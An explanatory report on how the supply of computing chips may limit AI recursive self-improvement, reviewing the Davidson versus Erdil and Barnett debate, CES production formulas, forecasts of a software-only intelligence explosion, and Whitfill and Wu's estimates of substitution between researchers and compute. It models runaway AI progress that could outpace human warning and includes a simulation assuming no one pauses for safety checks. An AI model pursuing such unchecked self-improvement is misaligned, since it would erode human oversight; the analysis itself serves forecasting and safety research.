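# Computing power as a limit on AI self-improvement

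## How computing power enters AI self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Some of this already happens daily. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. This work runs on specialised chips in data centres, and the supply of those chips grows more slowly than software can change. Economists, AI researchers and AI companies disagree about how far a shortage of chips holds self-improvement back. The answer affects how much warning people would have before AI systems became far more capable, and whether rules about chips could slow the process.

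AI researchers usually call computing power "compute". They measure it by counting single arithmetic operations (FLOP), or more loosely by the number of chips available for some period.

The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than the hardware used for AI today. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

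Good's conclusion, which he introduces with the word "then", depends on an assumption about computing power. Each new design has to be tested, built and run, so the conclusion follows only if there is enough hardware for all of that, or if each design needs so little that existing hardware will do. Good did expect the first such machine to need a great deal of hardware. In a remark from his paper quoted on organism.earth, he says it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing very many things at once, even with components that pulse a million times faster than the brain's. But his argument doesn't account for what the machine's successors would need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), gives two reasons the explosion might not arrive even after machines had taken over the design work: good ideas could become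 harder to find, or the process could run short of something essential.

### What the chips are for

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts over weeks or months until the model performs well. Training compute is the computing power used in the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. A company without enough training compute may know how to make a better model but be unable to make it at full size.

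Before the final training run, researchers test changes to the model's design, data and training method, often on smaller models, to learn which are worth keeping. These tests use experiment compute. When it runs short, ideas take longer to test, and the company has to commit to an expensive final run with less evidence.

Inference compute runs the finished model. Most people use it through chatbots, but the same chips can also run copies of the model that write code and do research inside the company. With too little inference compute, the company must run fewer copies or limit how much computation each one uses. Research compute consists of experiment compute and the inference compute used for AI research.

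These uses mostly share one stock of computing power, so a company can ease a shortage in one use by creating a shortage in another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for inference. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers.

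The division of research and development money is harder to see from outside. The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, which calculated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The other roughly 90 percent paid for scaling experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

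Both the numerator and the denominator are rough. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the GPT-4.5 run by multiplying ranges for the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter, and it also depends on a guess about how the company spread its research costs over several years. Still, if the final runs had cost twice the estimate, they would have been only a fifth of the total. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

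These figures are shares of spending. Shares of operations would probably be less lopsided, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, due to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. The 90 percent also covers more than experiments in the strict sense, since it includes generating artificial data, which is a use of inference. The figures are from 2024, and compute budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

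The estimate cannot show how much compute now goes to running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this for any company. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a family of models in July, provides one hint. It reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. The share must have been 1 percent or less at the start of that period, since it cannot exceed 100 percent. OpenAI did not disclose the current share.

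### The feedback loop

A company can run many copies of a model that is good enough to do some research, and one of them may find a better algorithm, a way of building or training a model that reaches the same capability with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures such gains. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so halving the compute needed doubles efficiency. The company can use the better algorithm with its usual training compute to get a more capable model. If the algorithm also reduces the compute needed to run a model, the company can instead run more copies on the same chips. Either way, the next round has more or better AI researchers looking for the next algorithm.

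Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and buys no more, and that training a model of a certain capability takes all of them 100 days. A new algorithm then makes training ten times more efficient. The company can now train an equally capable model in ten days, or train for the full 100 days and get a model that would have needed a million chips with the old algorithm. More efficient training doesn't necessarily make a model more efficient to run, but suppose running the model also takes a tenth of the computing power it did before. The chips that used to run 10,000 copies of the model as researchers can then run 100,000.

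To keep track of such gains, researchers use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute = *A* × *T*

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. In the example *T* stays where it was and *A* rises tenfold, so effective compute rises tenfold. In practice both have been growing. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and efficiency in pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) about threefold. Together that makes effective compute grow 12- to 15-fold a year. Other estimates of the efficiency gain, for the whole process of making a model, run as high as tenfold a year.

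The threefold gain might not continue if the supply of chips stopped growing, although the product form allows it. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold by one estimate, and in that case efficiency and compute are not really separate factors. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 100 adds nothing, because the better algorithms need more compute than the company has. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence, which is that perhaps researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because their employers were buying large amounts of compute, and would have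 found other kinds if chips had been scarce.

OpenAI has already run a small version of the loop. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote the code that does its arithmetic on the chips. Together with wider improvements to that code, this cut the cost of serving the company's models by 20 percent, enough for a quarter more output at the same cost. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on its "draft model", a smaller model that guesses the next few words for the large one to check, and made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. These savings are in inference, and OpenAI describes them mainly as a benefit to customers. They contribute to self-improvement only to the extent that OpenAI uses the freed chips for research.

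### Why the loop may slow down

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort. An AI company whose models do the research has a growing workforce, so its rate of progress depends on whether that workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

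Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress speeds up without any new chips. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. In that case AI is still doing useful research and each generation is still better than the one before, but progress slows down.

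This arithmetic leaves out experiments and assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. Whether this is right depends on whether researchers and chips are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when a researcher who is short of chips thinks longer before each experiment, tries the idea on a smaller model, or stops a bad run early. They are complements if neither is much use without the other, as with astronomers and telescopes. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, a number in the usual formula for combining labour and compute. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

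If the company with 100,000 chips in the earlier example keeps 20,000 of them for experiments, and each experiment uses ten chips for a day, it can run 2,000 experiments a day. With 10,000 AI researchers, each can run one every five days. With 100,000 researchers, the company still runs 2,000 experiments a day, so each can run one only every 50 days. Much of the gain from the larger workforce remains if it chooses experiments far better or finds ways to shrink them, but most of it is lost if the important ideas can be confirmed only in large runs.

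According to Anthropic's essay, writing code and running an experiment now take almost no human time but still require compute. The essay also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Human review of code was one such limit at Anthropic in mid-2026, and chips could be the next.

### Competing definitions

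People who argue about recursive self-improvement often mean different things by it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes these meanings in a note. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve it for feedback so strong that growth becomes faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people.

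Older writing on AI self-improvement described a single program improving itself. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 description of a "seed AI" built to understand and modify itself, and a similar passage from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system can design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. By the loosest definition, self-improvement has been going on for years, but the maximalist version had not happened by June 2026, as Anthropic acknowledged in its essay.

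Under Anthropic's maximalist definition, the trend leads to a system that can develop its own successor "given enough compute". According to the essay, once people are out of the process, the pace depends on how much compute is available and how fast the systems find ways to use less of it. A fully automated laboratory could therefore still be slow if it were short of chips, while a laboratory full of people could be speeding up.

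Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the term aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. In this report, recursive self-improvement means, in the broad sense, AI systems improving the process that makes their successors, however much of the work people still do. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim, and a software-only intelligence explosion is stronger still, because it requires runaway progress from better software alone, with no growth in the stock of chips.

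## The dispute over self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips

In spring 2025, researchers disagreed about what would happen if AI systems took over all the research at an AI company whose stock of chips had stopped growing. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software-only explosion was unlikely, because research also needs experiments, which require chips. Davidson replied in April with a research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

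The two sides began with similar views. Epoch AI had already estimated how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and Erdil and Barnett accepted that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Their disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### A formula with a ceiling

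Davidson restated the objection with a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In a factory, K stands for machines, L for workers and Y for output. Davidson lets K stand for compute, L for the labour that goes into AI research, and Y for the pace of software progress, with all three equal to 1 today. The number α is the weight on compute. He sets it to 0.5, so that a 1 percent increase in either input would at present speed up progress by about half a percent. The last number, ρ, is the elasticity of substitution σ in another form:

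ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

So ρ is positive when researchers and chips are substitutes and negative when they are complements.

A negative ρ puts a ceiling on the pace of progress. Raising a large number to a negative power gives a small one, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, and Y cannot rise above α^(1/ρ) × K. With K = 1 and α = 0.5, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 times at ρ = −0.4. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes an intermediate case called Cobb-Douglas. With the same K and α, Y is then the square root of L, which has no ceiling, although doubling the pace takes four times as much labour.

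With compute fixed, the formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not the total. A company at the 5.7 ceiling would still make almost six years' worth of software progress in its first year. After that, it would slow down because improvements would get harder to find and more labour could no longer make up for it.

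### The comparison with manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. They cited a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which estimated σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. Erdil and Barnett wrote that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. They did not show the calculation, and Davidson was unsure where the tenfold figure came from. In his reconstruction, described above, progress could become at most about six times as fast, and diminishing returns would then slow it down.

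Erdil and Barnett also point out that, among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though they concede that it can't show how far labour could replace experiments. They add that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have automated a good deal of researchers' work without any explosion of discoveries. But people still had to do the rest of that work, so a shortage of human time could explain the lack of an explosion at least as well as a shortage of chips.

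Erdil and Barnett call their own evidence low-quality. The evidence does not rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, and they present the comparison with other industries as a reason for caution.

Davidson's note gives several reasons why estimates from factories may not apply to an intelligence explosion. Economists made them in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The data are also messy, and nobody has tested the formula over so wide a range. These objections are fair, but they only weaken the case for −0.4 and don't show whether the true value is higher or lower.

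Two of Davidson's points do favour a number nearer to zero. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks. Davidson's explanation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that a factory cannot do much with a sudden influx of workers, but in time firms invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson also thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But some of that reorganisation would take compute. For example, a laboratory that wants to rely on small experiments must also run some large ones to learn which small results it can trust.

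Davidson also argues that the manufacturing data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, but they address differences in worker ability, which the factory estimates leave out.

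### Getting more out of the same chips

Smarter researchers could get more from the same chips by choosing and designing their experiments better, but only up to a point. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, choosing perfectly would produce ten times as many improvements. Any further gain would require ideas that each brought a larger improvement.

They could also run smaller experiments. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, asked AI researchers how they would fare with a tenth of their compute. They expected their progress to be 40 percent slower. In the CES formula with α at 0.5, the same cut slows progress by about three quarters at ρ = −0.4, and by about two thirds even in the Cobb-Douglas case. If the researchers are right, both versions overstate the importance of compute. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold cut, and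 a large AI workforce could leave each researcher with a hundredth or a thousandth of today's compute.

Davidson's reply about efficiency is more fundamental because it challenges the assumption that K is fixed. He argues that research needs experiments, and that a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips. This doubles K in the formula, and since the ceiling is proportional to K, it rises from 5.7 to 11.3. Better software would then increase both inputs.

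A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. If a useful experiment takes 1 percent of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however good its algorithms are. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the company's compute. He also points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run therefore fell considerably, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This shows that the supply of near-frontier experiments was not a hard limit on its own. It doesn't rule out such a limit in the future, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for the loss.

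Whether small experiments are enough depends partly on what kind of algorithms remain to be found. A University of Chicago team reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the top three advances all started at tiny scale.

Some improvements look unimpressive in a small test but help more in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson accepts that such algorithms count against a software explosion,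 because past research would have produced smaller gains if training runs had not grown. But he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and growth in compute over so short a time adds little to the measured gain. He has asked the companies to publish data that would test this.

In his April note, he also argues that researchers need only one good route around the shortage. The CES formula describes a process that stalls when any essential input stalls. He argues that AI could instead improve through better data, through software that helps a finished model use tools and check its work, or through extrapolation from small tests, and that AI researchers would focus on the routes where chips mattered least. Having several routes makes a complete standstill less likely, but it helps less with speed, since the company must still test whether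 its new data or tools work, and easy gains on any one route may run out.

Apart from this argument, Davidson puts the most weight on one about the ceiling itself. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by less than ten times, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up by less than 30. The economic estimates of ρ he had heard of ran from −1.2 to −0.15, and nearly all of them imply ceilings below 30. He therefore puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. He based this judgement on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what so much labour could do. Because he chose the range of ρ to fit his view of the maximum speed-up, the range is not separate evidence for that view. Davidson notes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

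He concludes that a shortage of compute probably would not stop an explosion early on, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown enormously. The table only partly supports this. With ten times the labour, the two ends of his range give similar results, 2.8 and 3.2, but with a thousand times the labour they already differ by a factor of three.

### What the growth of compute since 2012 implies

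The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the formula itself, which treats compute and labour symmetrically. If a fixed supply of compute limits what labour can do, then a fixed supply of labour must also limit what compute can do. That is hard to reconcile with the history of the field. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that the compute available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, the year of AlexNet, an image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks, while research labour at the frontier had varied by only three or four.

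If compute and labour are in balance today, with ρ at −0.4, and in 2012 compute was a hundred million times scarcer and labour a thousand times scarcer, then the formula implies that compute was almost the only limit on progress in 2012, and that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1 percent. Greenblatt found this hard to believe. The formula also predicts that companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but that share has not shrunk.

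Davidson agreed that this was a compelling objection to the simple model, and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he thought a sceptic could answer it by letting K stand for the number of near-frontier experiments. He guessed that this number has shrunk a little, rather than growing by eight orders of magnitude, while research labour, after allowing for duplicated effort and falling average quality, has grown perhaps tenfold in a decade. With ρ at −0.4, a tenfold change would make experiments scarcer relative to labour but leave extra researchers well worth having, which roughly matches how the companies behave. Defining K this way would also explain their spending, since a company whose training runs keep growing must buy more chips just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

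Greenblatt offered a thought experiment that also applies to this version, about a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He thinks it might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be a strange coincidence if the benefit of better and faster researchers stopped at exactly the level humans happen to have reached. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the revised model, though not a decisive one. The formula does allow some asymmetry. At ρ = −0.4, cutting labour to a tenth slows progress by a factor of about four, while raising it tenfold speeds progress up by a factor of only 2.4.

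The history since 2012 is a serious problem for anyone who applies the manufacturing figure to raw compute, but much less of one for a sceptic who counts large experiments. The two versions of the argument give different forecasts because better software lets a company run more experiments at a given level of capability, but not more large experiments.

### Forecasts of how far software alone could go

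In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden published a forecast through Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation begins when a company has AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It assumes that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into one.

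A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, with both chips and software improving. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of that progress. Three years of progress in one, which they think more likely than not, would therefore require software to advance six times as fast as before. With K fixed and ρ = −0.4, software could advance at most 5.7 times as fast, so this outcome would be impossible if AI research were like manufacturing. Ten years in one would require software to advance 20 times as fast, which would take 100,000 times as much labour at ρ = −0.2.

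Their simulation has no ceiling of this kind, because they set σ to 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. They chose ranges for the other main quantities and ran the model many times with values drawn from them:

- The first AI researchers make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- Software doubles between 0.4 and 3.6 times, with a median of 1.2, each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if this number, called *r*, is above 1, and slows down if it is below.
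- Software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. As it gets closer, *r* falls towards zero.

The median for *r* is only just above the threshold, and Davidson and Houlden reached it by making a series of rough adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled that estimate because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raised it again to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines on which to find new algorithms, and to 1.2 because people and earlier AI systems would already have made the easier improvements. The doubling is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.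 Without it, the median *r* would be about 0.6, below the threshold, and progress would slow from the start.

The choice of σ matters just as much. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, progress speeds up only while a 1 percent increase in labour adds more than about 0.42 percent to the research input. When σ is 1, it always adds 0.5 percent. When σ is about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), it would add only about 0.2 percent once labour had grown 900-fold. Progress would then jump when the AI researchers arrived and slow down afterwards, unless better software also produced enough extra experiments. Davidson and Houlden cut *r* from 4 to 3 to allow for scarcer experiments, but that correction is much smaller than the effect of lowering σ to 0.83.

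Self-improvement could still be dangerous even if it slowed over time. Eth and Davidson worked through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, yet software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. The outcome depends heavily on the size of the first jump, which Davidson and Houlden estimated largely from surveys and the same Cobb-Douglas formula.

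They are least sure about the distance to the limits of software. Much of their estimate comes from a comparison with the human brain, which they think learns from far too little data for its size. They applied the Chinchilla scaling laws, a set of findings about the best balance between a model's size and its training data, and concluded that a better balance might achieve the same performance with 10 to 100,000 times less compute. James Tillman, a colleague of Davidson's, doubts this. The problem, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), is that the ideal brain on this reasoning would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

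The main result holds in two variants of the simulation. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new model changes almost nothing. If AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of three years of progress in one year is 59 percent and the chance of ten rises to 32 percent, though Davidson and Houlden used more favourable values of *r* and of the limits for this version. They say readers should take at most one significant figure of any result seriously. Their published forecast was unchanged at the end of October 2026, and Forethought was still recommending it as further reading in November.

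Other estimates are similarly inconclusive. In April 2025 Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, this would be five years of progress in one, so the estimate fits between the two August figures. He added that he was not sure he disagreed with Epoch AI about the final answer. A newer model, in the research organisation GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, produced a software explosion in 49 percent of simulations.

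Erdil has moved some way towards Davidson's view. According to the description of an April 2025 interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, neither Erdil nor Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he had left Epoch AI to found a company, thought an intelligence explosion plausible. By November 2026 Erdil was at Google DeepMind, and he told Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-only explosion within three years. He also said that the evidence was still too weak for high confidence. Davidson's estimate, unlike Erdil's, had no deadline, so their views may be closer than their figures are.

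Neither of them has a reliable value of σ for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from data on four AI companies, but two versions of the calculation gave conflicting results.

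## An estimate from four laboratories' spending

Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. How AI companies responded should show how easily they can replace people with chips. Whitfill and Wu, of MIT and Yale, used this in August 2025 to make the first estimate of σ from AI research itself. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

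### Three conditions for explosive growth

The study starts from an equation for the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and θ is a scaling constant. K is experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu call research compute, and L is research labour. F combines K and L into research effort, using the constant-elasticity formula from the dispute over manufacturing. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. When φ is 1, constant effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year, but when φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks because ideas get harder to find.

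Now suppose a company has an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of copies it can run is proportional to A, so research labour grows as algorithms improve. Growth is explosive if its percentage rate then keeps rising. Whether that happens depends on σ, and in one case also on γ, the weight on compute in F:

| Value of σ | Condition for explosive growth |
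|---|---|
| Below 1 (complements) | φ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 (substitutes) | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits what additional research effort can achieve, so growth can keep speeding up only if each improvement makes the next one easier in percentage terms. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI researchers.

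When σ is 1, research effort has no ceiling. Doubling A doubles the labour and multiplies research effort by 2^(1 − γ), where 1 − γ is labour's share, so λ is multiplied by 1 − γ in the condition. When σ is above 1, labour can largely replace computing power once there is enough of it. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and λ appears in the condition without the factor 1 − γ.

With the illustrative values φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 2/3, the left-hand side is 1.2 if σ is above 1, 0.67 if σ is exactly 1, and 0.4 if σ is below 1. Only the first case explodes, and it exceeds the threshold of 1 by a modest margin. The condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio, 1.33 in the example, is the *r* of the earlier forecasts before any correction for scarce experiments.

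### How budgets reveal σ

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of chips and staff for the amount of research it wanted to do, and that AI systems did none of the research before 2025. With H for human staff, w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the cheapest mix satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

σ is therefore the slope of the line when compute per employee is plotted against the relative price of labour on logarithmic axes. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 1 doubles its compute per employee, and compute's share of its budget stays the same. With a σ of 0.5, it buys only 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and compute's share falls.

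The slope in the data was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if relative wages doubled. Chips and researchers would be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

That calculation uses raw compute. The second version of the study counts the near-frontier experiments a company can afford instead, as Davidson suggested a sceptic could:

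E = x × (experiment compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000.

In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

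### Why the same data give opposite answers

A hypothetical company doubles its staff over several years, while wages stay the same and the price of compute falls by 90%. Its training runs and its experiment compute both grow 100-fold. It therefore spends ten times as much on experiments and twice as much on staff.

The company has 50 times as much raw compute per employee after a tenfold change in relative prices, which gives a σ of about 1.7. It moved its budget towards the input that got cheaper, as companies do when they can substitute one input for another.

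Compute became more expensive when measured in near-frontier experiments. Each experiment needs 100 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number of experiments, but half as many per employee. That gives a σ of about 0.3, because the company spent much more on experiments instead of substituting staff for them.

Random error is unlikely to explain the gap between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu also calculated wider standard errors, 0.66 for the first and 0.42 for the second, that allow for mistakes in the underlying data. Even with these, the first estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the second is more than two below it. The figure of 0.7 that sceptics take from manufacturing is within two standard errors of the second estimate.

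The study offers a reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ greatly. However, the way the study measures experiment compute weakens this test.

### Problems with the data

No company publishes a yearly figure for experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it from a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year, and they call the resulting estimate the coarsest of their variables.

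Later evidence contradicts the study's ratio. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies a ratio of about 9, which is 27 times the study's. The shares that Denain and Wu found imply ratios of about 3.4 at MiniMax and 7 at Z.ai. Part of the gap may come from how the spending was labelled. The reported figures were $3 billion for "training" and $1 billion for "research", but Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two, and much of the training money probably went to experiments.

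An error in the ratio doesn't by itself bias the estimate of σ if the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, because the constant absorbs the error. The same reasoning answers an objection from a commenter on an early version of the study, who calculated that its method valued OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company had reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. The estimate would be biased if the ratio changed as chips got cheaper and training runs grew. The newer estimates can't show whether it did, since they cover about a year for each company.

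Even a correct constant ratio would be a problem for the second version. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments changes only if x does. The calculation then measures how staff numbers moved with prices and the size of training runs, and it contains no information about what companies do when they can run more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they are in effect holding the number of experiments constant and that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". The assumption also makes their test of the two versions unreliable. Because they calculate experiment compute from training compute, adding training compute as a control could change σ even if the raw version were correct.

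The labour figures also have gaps. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, which is harmless only if researchers have stayed a constant share of employees. That is doubtful for OpenAI, which began as a research laboratory and now runs ChatGPT. The study has good wage data only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise relies on sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The sample size is slightly unclear, because the study reports 27 observations but the years listed for the four companies add up to 25.

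Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways. With DeepMind alone, σ is 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for experiments, close to the main results. With data from 2020 onwards, the raw estimate falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it no longer rules out complements. Changing how they calculate the price of compute gives 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar to the main result, but it is below 1, while the main raw estimate is above 1.

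The 0.89 matches a correction from the discussion of the early version. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, as Davidson argues, the price of compute has fallen faster than the price of chips. But the correction seems incomplete. Better algorithms also give a company more effective compute from the same chips, and the 0.89 appears to come from adjusting only the price of compute, not the quantity. Adjusting both should put σ between 1 and 2.58.

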